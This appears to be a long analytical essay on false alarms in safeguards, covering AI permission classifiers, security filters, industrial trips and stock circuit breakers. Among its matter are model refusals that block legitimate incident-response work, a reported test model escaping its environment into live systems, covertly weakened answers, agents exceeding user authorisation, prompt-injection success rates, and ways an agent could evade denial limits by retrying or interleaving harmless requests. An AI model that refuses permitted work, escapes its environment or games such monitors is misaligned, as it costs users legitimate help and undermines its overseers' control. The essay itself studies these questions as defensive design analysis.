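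Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, and so would distrust, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command's position wasn't random, the testers who had seen 50 or more prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position.

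The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, before many prompts could have tired them. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or failed to understand the command. The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed, but people in the search experiments missed far fewer targets. Those people knew they were looking for something, whereas the testers were trying to write code.

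### Paid testers and a company with a product to promote

The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task itself. Rewards help too, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger influence than reward. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

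Developers protecting their own projects might therefore catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even at four times that rate, they would catch only 54%, far below the classifier's 89%. The finding that people miss many dangerous commands is fairly secure, though the exact rate in ordinary work is uncertain.

The classifier's figure deserves more suspicion because Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and "clearly dangerous" commands may be the ones its classifier handles best. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. The study's main comparison also leaves out how often people and the classifier stopped harmless commands.

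Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of paid testers, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if serious harm was equally common in both modes.

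### Whether fewer, larger decisions restore attention

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. So people who approve nearly every command still read and dispute requests that seem worth their time.

There are good reasons to expect people to review plans more carefully than individual prompts. A user who is willing to spend ten minutes on reviews can give six seconds to each of 100 prompts or two minutes to each of five plans. Grouping commands into plans also means that a larger share of reviews will involve a dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, independently of the others, and each plan covers 50 commands, about 5% of plans will contain a dangerous one. The search experiments suggest that people are better at finding things that appear this often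 than things that are rarer.

But a user may reject a plan without noticing any danger, because it is too complicated or because they have changed their mind about what they want. The plan may also describe a goal without listing the command that would delete the wrong files, and approving it by mistake could permit 50 actions instead of one.

Similar caution applies in hospitals. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, doubling the share they accepted from 7% to 14%. But if pharmacists had always overridden the retired alerts, removing enough of them would double that share even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully. Retiring the alerts still saved them time, which is a good reason to do it.

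Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if these reviews are rare and the user can see what is at stake. We don't yet know whether people would catch more dangerous actions this way. Anthropic could find out by planting dangerous steps in the plans it shows to testers, as it did with single commands, and counting how many the testers reject for the right reason.

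## When an opponent decides how many alarms there are

A company's security team, unlike a nurse, may face false alarms that someone set off on purpose. Some attackers would benefit if the team stopped reading its alarms, and others would benefit if an alarm shut down the service.

### Why the measured error rate stops being useful

A false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmless inputs in the test. An opponent who supplies the inputs chooses the mix, and can send only the kind that the safeguard most often misjudges. The filter described earlier, which blocked about 0.5% of ordinary harmless traffic, would block 30% of an opponent's requests if all of them were harmless but borderline. If the filter always treats the same request the same way, the opponent can resend only the blocked requests and raise the rate to 100%.

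The 0.5% false alarm rate now determines only how long the opponent has to search. Someone trying ordinary traffic at random would find a false alarm after about 200 attempts. Halving the rate to 0.25% halves the false alarms for honest users, but the opponent only has to make about 200 more attempts, one time.

When a filter refuses an opponent's own request, usually only the opponent is harmed. To harm other people, the opponent has to overload something they share, such as a team of reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers can handle 600 alarms a day and normally receive 540. An opponent who provokes another 600 raises the total to 1,140, so the team can read only 53% of them. If the reviewers choose at random, an alarm from a real break-in has a 47% chance of going unread. Reading everything would take at least nine more reviewers, or $3,600 a day at $400 each, while the opponent pays for 600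 requests. Grouping similar alarms makes the attack harder because the opponent then has to vary the inputs, and limiting how many alarms one account can cause means the opponent needs many accounts.

### Failing open or failing closed

Sometimes a safeguard can't reach a decision, for example because it has crashed or run out of time. It can then fail open, which lets the input through, or fail closed, which blocks it. When the power fails, the lock on a fire exit should fail open and the lock on a bank vault should fail closed.

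If nobody is trying to cause these failures, the choice between failing open and failing closed may hardly matter. Suppose a scanner fails to decide on one file in 10,000, and one file in 1,000 is malicious. If the two are unrelated, failing open lets through one extra malicious file in every ten million files scanned. But an opponent who can cause the failure at will can get every malicious file they send past a scanner that fails open.

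Failing closed stops those files but helps a different opponent. Anyone who can make the scanner fail on a legitimate file can keep that file from its owner, and anyone who can do so repeatedly can stop the service.

| | Opponent wants to get something through | Opponent wants to stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fails open | Succeeds | Gains nothing |
| Safeguard fails closed | Gains nothing | Succeeds |

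The designer has to decide which loss would be worse. If a break-in costs a company $1 million and a stoppage costs $50,000, failing closed is cheaper unless opponents can cause more than 20 stoppages for each break-in it prevents. On an emergency phone line, where people could die because of a stoppage, the same comparison would favour failing open. Passing undecided cases to a person avoids choosing in advance, but the opponent can then flood that person with cases.

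AI has made this problem more urgent because a language model can refuse to finish a task. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that attackers in 2026 tried to make AI malware scanners refuse to continue.

### Treating a refusal as a warning

One reply is that a refusal is itself suspicious. Most harmless files don't cause a malware scanner to refuse, so the software could hold back any file that does.

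How well this works depends on how often harmless files also cause refusals. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious, and the scanner refuses 20% of malicious files but only 0.01% of harmless ones. A refusal multiplies the odds of malice by 2,000, to about 2 to 1, which makes it a better alarm than most described so far. At a security company, many harmless files discuss attacks or contain samples of malicious code. If the scanner refuses 2% of the harmless files there, a refusal multiplies the odds by only ten, and about 99% of the refused files are harmless.

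Attackers would also adapt. Once the system holds any file that triggers a refusal, someone trying to get malware through has no reason to provoke one. This helps the defender, although refusals would then be a weaker sign of malice. But an opponent who wants to block legitimate files can still do so by provoking refusals, because a system that holds refused files fails closed. The damage is small if the system holds one file and continues with the rest, but large if one refusal stops the whole queue.

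The software also has to record "refused" separately from "found nothing". A program that only checks whether the scanner reported malware will treat a refusal as a clean result, and its designers may not realise that it fails open.

### Defenders whose work looks like an attack

People who investigate computer break-ins work with malicious code, stolen passwords and attack techniques all day, so most of what they ask an AI model is borderline. Bianco (2026) argues that this has become dangerous in *The safety penalty*, published in August on the blog of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. If a model refuses 10% of an analyst's requests and each refusal means 15 minutes of manual work, an investigation with 100 requests takes two and a half hours longer.

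Bianco's main example, reported second-hand, is from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, running without its guardrails for a test, broke out of the test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and the switch delayed its response. Bianco thinks most companies would have struggled to switch at all, because running open models isn't their business.

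According to Bianco, attackers don't have this problem because they can choose models with few restrictions. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and either have a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse.

Cisco sells security products, and Talos offers incident response services, so both benefit if companies worry that their AI tools will fail in a crisis. But Rob T. Lee's experience with Fable 5, which CSO reported, supports the complaint about refusals, because the model diverted incident response work that Anthropic counts as benign.

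The comparison with attackers is less convincing. Bianco also says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a security team could set one up before the next incident and use it for all its sensitive work, which would remove most of the penalty. If the gap is still large, the filters keep something valuable from attackers, which gives defenders some protection in return for the lost time.

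On 24 November, after the essay appeared, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the centre said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. It added that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The use of open models supports Bianco's point, since a company's filters can't reach them, but the use of resellers counts against it, because people who buy access to a commercial model this way normally still face its filters.

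A wave of attacks can be a reason to relax a filter. Suppose 1,000 defenders and ten attackers ask a filtered model about malware in a normal week. During a wave, the number of defenders triples as more companies investigate break-ins, but the number of attackers on this service only doubles because other attackers use open models. The ratio of attackers to defenders falls from 1:100 to 1:150, so a given request is less likely to be malicious. An operator who saw only that suspicious requests had tripled might tighten the filter when defenders most needed the model.

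### How one bypass widened a filter

Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past its safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including US citizens, whom the order did not bar.

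Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It believes the bypass gave users access only to routine defensive work, which the filter was blocking as a precaution. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

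It came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for the improvement but none for the extra false alarms. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and an opponent can look for another, so it has the same weakness as a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic.

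These details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and the government may have had concerns that the company doesn't mention. Still, if Anthropic's tests are right, the wider filter blocked almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Its main benefit may have been that it helped bring the model back.

Filters tend to widen after a bypass because blocking only the reported prompts would achieve little. An attacker could reword them, so the new filter has to cover similar requests as well, and many of those come from people fixing their own code. Suppose each such patch flags another 0.2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. After *n* patches, the share of harmless requests flagged is

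1 − 0.998ⁿ,

which is 2% after ten patches and 9.5% after 50. No single patch would seem worth arguing about.

The company also has more to fear from an open bypass, which can take its best model offline for weeks, than from an overly wide filter, whose false alarms bring complaints spread over thousands of users. This gives opponents another way to make the model less useful: they could publish a series of trivial bypasses, and the company's patches would cause more false alarms. Nothing suggests that the Amazon researchers wanted to do this to Fable 5.

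### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable 5's filter for frontier AI development made the model's answers to flagged requests worse instead of passing the requests to another model. Anthropic at first hid this filter from users. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release.

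Anthropic's statement of 11 June, reposted by a forum user (frb, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*), explains why a visible filter would bring more false positives: "Making the safeguards visible makes them easier to work around". A notice that directs an honest user to another model also shows an attacker that the request failed, so the attacker can keep changing it until the notice stops appearing. To compensate, the designer can widen the safety margin so that a request that barely gets through is probably still harmless.

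The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the hidden filter was better for honest users. Someone who sees a fallback notice loses about a minute, while an engineer who unknowingly follows deliberately weakened advice could lose weeks. Even if the visible filter flagged ten times as many harmless requests, the hidden one would do more harm overall if each of its mistakes did more than ten times as much harm.

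Hidden weakening also affects people whose requests the filter never touches. In Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model for his own work of building AI models. A user in his position has to double-check every answer, because a weakened answer looks like any other.

The filter was also only partly secret, because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card. A determined opponent could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's to look for signs of weakening. Ordinary users who hadn't read the 319-page card were the least likely to notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

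When users can see that a filter has blocked them, they can at least report mistakes, and those reports can help developers narrow the filter. When Anthropic announced the change, it told users how to report a mistaken block in each of its products and said it would use the reports to tune the classifiers.

### What would let a filter narrow again

Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filters over the summer and improved its biology filter in August. With the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic thus replaced its wider July filter with a more permissive one after about two months.

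Part of the change was to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. In tests before Fable 5.1's release, an outside company got the model to identify known vulnerabilities and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic says its current policy permits this. It sounds close to what the Amazon researchers had achieved in June, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers' examples used source code. If they did, much of the behaviour that preceded a 19-day suspension was permitted by September.

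Better detectors and verified access can both make room for a narrower filter, but neither helps a company decide how to respond on the day someone reports a bypass. For that, Anthropic has proposed a severity rating, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a bypass on four questions:

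- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a level, except that a bypass that gives attackers nothing new automatically gets level 0. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would have been at level 0. An agreed scale might then have given the government a reason to leave the model online while it examined the report. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about how to assess future bypasses even after the model returned.

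The automatic zero also protects against an opponent who wants the filter to block more. Publishing a bypass raises its score on the last question, because anyone can then find it, so without the rule an opponent could make a trivial bypass look serious just by publicising it.

Other parts of the draft would keep filters wide. Reviewers can raise a provisional level if they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it. If the formula rates 20 bypasses one level too high and 20 one level too low, and reviewers notice half the errors of each kind, they can correct ten of the low ratings but none of the high ones. That leaves 20 ratings too high and ten too low. Erring in this direction may be justified when a miss could be catastrophic, but it makes the scale less useful for deciding that a bypass can be left alone.

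It also matters who does the scoring, because AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer low ratings and officials who might be blamed for an attack have a reason to prefer high ones. Independent reviewers could score the same bypasses without seeing each other's ratings. If those ratings often differed by a level or more, the scale would do little to settle a dispute like the one in June.

A bypass can also become less serious as other tools catch up, as in Anthropic's example of the Log4Shell flaw. But lowering its rating doesn't narrow the filter unless someone also removes the patch. The company could set a date to rescore each bypass, and remove the patch if the bypass had fallen to level 0 and the patch protected against nothing else.

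The scale measures only the harm a bypass could do, so it isn't enough to decide whether a wider filter is worth having. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, a patch that flags another 0.2% of them interrupts 20,000 more. That could be justified to close a level 4 bypass, but it is hard to justify for a level 1 bypass. Outsiders could judge such decisions much better if companies published the number of extra false alarms alongside the share of attacks blocked.

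## What should happen when the alarm sounds

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response as well as the detector, and changing the response can be easier than building a better detector. A patch that wrongly flags 20,000 requests a day does little damage if each mistake delays someone by a few seconds, but it is intolerable if each mistake shuts down a service.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When the response is safe |
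|---|---|---|
| Shut down the whole system | Everyone loses the service until someone restarts it | Stopping and restarting are not dangerous themselves |
| Refuse one action | One task loses one step | Nothing urgent depends on that step |
| Switch to a fallback | The difference in quality between the two services | The fallback can't do the same harm |
| Ask a person | The person's time and the wait for an answer | The action can wait, and the person understands it |
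| Refuse and give a reason | One more attempt, if there is a safer way | The safeguard also checks the next attempt |

These drawbacks vary with the setting. A stationary robot is harmless in an empty hall but blocks people in a crowd, and Fable 5's fallback hindered specialists much more than it hindered casual users. Stopping to ask a question causes little delay only if somebody is there to answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m. If a false alarm had made the agent stop at 10:30 to ask a question and nobody had been there to answer, the engineer would have lost a night's work, even if the answer took only ten seconds.

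The available responses also affect how much evidence a safeguard needs before it acts. Suppose a harmful action does 10,000 units of damage. Refusing it with a reason prevents 90% of the damage, because the agent sometimes does the same harm another way, and a false alarm costs 1 unit. A shutdown prevents all the damage, but a false alarm costs 500 units. If *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected costs are

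- do nothing: 10,000*p*
- refuse with a reason: 1,000*p* + (1 − *p*)
- shut down: 500(1 − *p*).

Refusing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.01% and 33%, and shutting down has the lowest above that. A safeguard that could only shut the system down should act only when *p* was above 4.8%. It would have to allow an action with a 4% chance of being harmful, even though refusing that action, if it could, would lose little.

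OpenAI (2026) uses a scale of this kind for its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can run common harmless commands freely, but needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites and can't reach some sites at all. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system reads the logs of the user's requests and Codex's actions. It passes its analysis to the security team, which can then separate harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response.

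### False shutdowns in industry

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic systems that close valves or stop equipment when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each of these safety functions. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, says that engineers often neglect this and concentrate on the chance that the system will fail when needed.

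A false trip stops production, and investigating it and restarting the plant give people more opportunities to make mistakes. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) adds that false trips stress equipment and that restoring the system can be hazardous. A more sensitive detector can therefore make a plant more dangerous. For example, if it prevents one extra accident every 10,000 years but causes two more false trips a year, and one restart in 10,000 leads to an accident, it causes twice as many accidents as it prevents.

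Some false trips are immediately dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, describe an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that wrongly closes the outlet of a production separator, a vessel used in oil and gas processing. They also explain that a fire detector may trip falsely because it mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire, or because it correctly detects a flame from welding. The welding flame is a borderline input because a detector that only looks for flames can't distinguish it from a dangerous one.

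### Requiring two detectors to agree

Adding equipment can make a system safer but more prone to false trips. If a pipeline has two shutdown valves in a row, either can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also stop it by mistake.

Voting reduces this problem. Suppose a plant has three independent detectors, each of which trips falsely 1% of the time and misses 5% of real dangers. If the plant shuts down when any two agree, a false trip requires at least two false alarms at once:

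3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

A miss requires at least two detectors to miss the same danger:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

| Rule for shutting down | False trips | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree before sounding the alarm produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than using a single detector. Moving one detector's threshold can't reduce both, because it doesn't add the new information that the other two detectors provide.

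Two-of-three voting helps less if the same thing can fool all three detectors. Engineers use β for the share of a detector's failures that have a cause in common with the others. If β is 15% for both kinds of error, voting gives about 0.17% false trips, nearly six times the rate with independent detectors, and 1.3% misses, almost twice the rate. If every error is shared, the rates are 1% and 5%, the same as with one detector.

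Ye's formula shows how much shared causes matter over a plant's lifetime. If λ is the rate at which each detector trips falsely and *T* is the average time needed to repair it, the false-trip rate with two-of-three voting is

6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ.

The first term counts overlapping independent failures, and the second counts shared ones. If each detector trips falsely once in ten years and needs three days to repair, with β at 15%, overlapping independent failures would cause a false trip about once in 2,800 years, and shared causes about once in 67 years. Further improvement therefore has to come almost entirely from removing shared causes.

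Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 15% for fire and gas detectors, about double the 7% in an industry handbook. This figure covers failures to detect danger, and β for false trips may differ. For instance, a stuck valve may fail to close in an emergency but won't close by mistake.

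Three identical flame detectors will all respond to the same welding flame, so β is likely to be high where people weld often. Three AI classifiers trained on the same examples could likewise all flag a harmless question about how to "kill" a program. Voting helps more when the detectors use different evidence, such as flame and heat in a plant, or a request's wording and the user's verified identity in a chatbot.

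### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading on a stock market when prices move too far. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the value of the Chinese stock market. A 5% move from the previous day's close would stop all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day.

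On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading stopped, then resumed, and the index reached the 7% limit at 1:33. The next day the regulator defended the system, saying that the halt had had some calming effect and that the market needed time to adapt, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 12 minutes of opening. After the 15-minute halt, it took no more than two minutes to reach 7%, which closed the market for the day after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. According to Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said the system was not the main reason for the slump but did more harm than good. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors sell as the index approaches the limit and so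 make it fall faster.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how the prospect of a trading halt could push a stock index towards the limit that triggers it. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell beforehand, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. This brings the index closer to the limit and gives others more reason to sell. A smoke alarm doesn't have this problem, because a fire doesn't grow faster when the alarm is about to sound.

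Researchers disagree about how strong the effect was in China. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues analysed second-by-second prices of futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but the chance of a further fall did not increase and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. The researchers found no such pattern during a large price movement when there was no circuit breaker. In *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, Xiang and Lu (2023) examined more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further near the limits. The effect was larger for the all-day halt than for the 15-minute one, as we would expect if investors feared being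 unable to sell.

All those observations come from four halts on two days, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Jian and colleagues say there were no major economic shocks in the period, but Shanghai Daily reported that the yuan had fallen to a five-year low and that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market rose almost 2% the day after the suspension, but according to Li (2016), in *Regulator to manage IPO pace*, state-controlled funds were buying shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that the circuit breaker had caused the fall. Li also quotes an analyst, Hong Hao, who called the circuit breaker "a magnifier, but not trigger" of volatility, which fits the evidence reasonably well.

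Evidence from the United States is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that, between 2013 and 2020, volatility in US stock futures rose as the market approached its circuit breaker. The World Federation of Exchanges studied four US halts in March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that prices stabilised after trading resumed. The federation represents exchanges, which may make it more favourable to halts, but its study is a reason not to assume that every halt causes a rush to sell.

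Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said China's limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. The US limits are 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last ends the trading day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports Chen's advice to set wider limits in markets that normally fluctuate more, and to look for signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder before the US halts in March 2020. If that is right, those halts may have been false shutdowns, even though real price falls triggered them.

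### How auto mode handles a refusal

Stopping a single action is usually less disruptive than stopping everything. Claude Code's auto mode blocks only the action and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while unattended runs started in manual mode.

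The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. A classifier checks most other actions, including web requests and most system commands, against more than 20 rules about matters such as destroying data or weakening security. It also judges whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches from a shared server.

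The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and leaves out the contents so that an attacker can't influence the classifier with hidden instructions. A separate detector scans the contents and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. Leaving out this material also deprives the classifier of some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

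The quick first stage errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about each flagged action before deciding. The second stage cuts the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

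Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 checked actions, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms avoided. Anthropic calls false positives "survivable" because each normally leads to one retry instead of ending the task. If a retry takes a minute, the second stage saves 13 hours for each extra dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the agent might overwrite a test file, but not if it might publish a company's source code. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending private data outside the company. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

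Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The announcement doesn't include a new false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether false alarms increased.

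### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit project files and run commands but can't reach the internet by default. It has to ask permission to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second AI agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, so the automatic reviewer had to consider only 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720.

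In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1% and denied 0.9%. Some of those denials were probably correct, since people often approve requests without reading them carefully, so the false alarm rate was probably below 0.9%. The 0.9% also can't be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two systems check different sets of actions.

Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. We don't know how many of those denials were false alarms, but when one was, Codex usually found another way to do the task instead of abandoning it. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also caught 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions when the tests covered three main kinds, but 90.2% when they included others, such as destructive deletions.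 The researchers say most of the additional misses were not serious.

Auto-review's reviewer can read what Codex has received from files and commands, whereas auto mode withholds this content from its classifier. Reading it gives the reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to instructions attackers have hidden there. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of such attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model with Auto-review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode.

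The comparison is weak evidence about which reviewer is better. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so most of the difference came from the models themselves. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding it stopped more than two-thirds of them. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### What repeated denials mean

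Giving the agent a reason for a refusal can help it find a safer approach, but can also help a misbehaving agent evade the safeguard. If a classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block the next, but the risk still grows with each attempt.

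Both companies therefore interrupt an agent after repeated denials. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. An approved request resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could avoid the limit of three by mixing harmless requests with harmful ones. The second limit makes this harder because it also counts denials that aren't consecutive.

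Three denials in a row don't prove that the agent is misbehaving, because false alarms tend to cluster within a task, as explained earlier. If false alarms were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce three in a row only about once in 16 million sets of three actions.

In an invented example of 100,000 sessions, the agent keeps trying to do something harmful in 100 of them, and the filter blocks each attempt with a probability of 83%. In another 500, the task is harmless, but the filter misclassifies it and blocks each attempt with a probability of 80%. About 57 of the harmful sessions and 256 of the harmless ones will begin with three denials, so the filter is wrong in about four out of five sessions that begin this way.

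The agent's next attempt can help show which explanation is right. If the filter blocks one password and the agent searches for another, the agent is probably ignoring the restriction. If the agent proposes a clearly safer action and the filter blocks that too, the filter is probably at fault. A filter that blocks the same ordinary command in many unrelated sessions also suggests a fault in the filter. Sometimes neither is at fault because the user's instructions were vague, and a short question would clear them up.

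OpenAI collects some of this evidence by tracking how often users override denials and which commands its reviewer often has to check. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer can still refuse it. If the reviewer often has to check ordinary actions, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox so those actions no longer need approval. Codex treats timeouts separately from denials because a timeout doesn't mean the reviewer found a problem.

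Returning control to a person is a sensible response to repeated denials because it doesn't assume that the agent is at fault. Ending an unattended run is riskier. It may be the only way to stop a misbehaving agent, but if the filter is wrong, the shutdown interrupts legitimate work and could leave a database half-updated. It would be better for the agent to save its work, continue with tasks that don't depend on the blocked action and leave a question for someone to answer in the morning. This would be safe only if the remaining tasks couldn't contribute to the harm.

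Auto mode's limit of 20 denials per session also penalises long runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average. OpenAI's limit of ten denials in the last 50 reviews avoids this, because old false alarms drop out of the count. But an agent that made one harmful attempt in every ten requests would have only five denials in any 50 reviews, so it could continue indefinitely. A designer could use the moving window for ordinary denials and a fixed limit for the most serious ones, such as attempts to send private data outside the company.

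## Why safeguards get switched off, avoided or relaxed

A stricter safeguard can sometimes protect less than a lenient one, because people may respond by switching it off. For example, if an agent stops work overnight because it has reached its limit of denials, the safeguard has worked as designed, but the owner may run the agent with no checks the next evening.

The argument has three premises:

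1. False alarms impose costs on people who can escape the safeguard, by switching it off, going round it or moving to another product.
2. Some of these people do escape, and more of them do so as false alarms become more frequent.
3. A safeguard that someone has escaped protects nothing.

If escapes rise fast enough, there is a point beyond which more strictness means less protection. Let *d* be the share of harm that a safeguard stops while it is on, and *u* the share of all potential harm that arises while it is off. The safeguard then stops

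*d*(1 − *u*)

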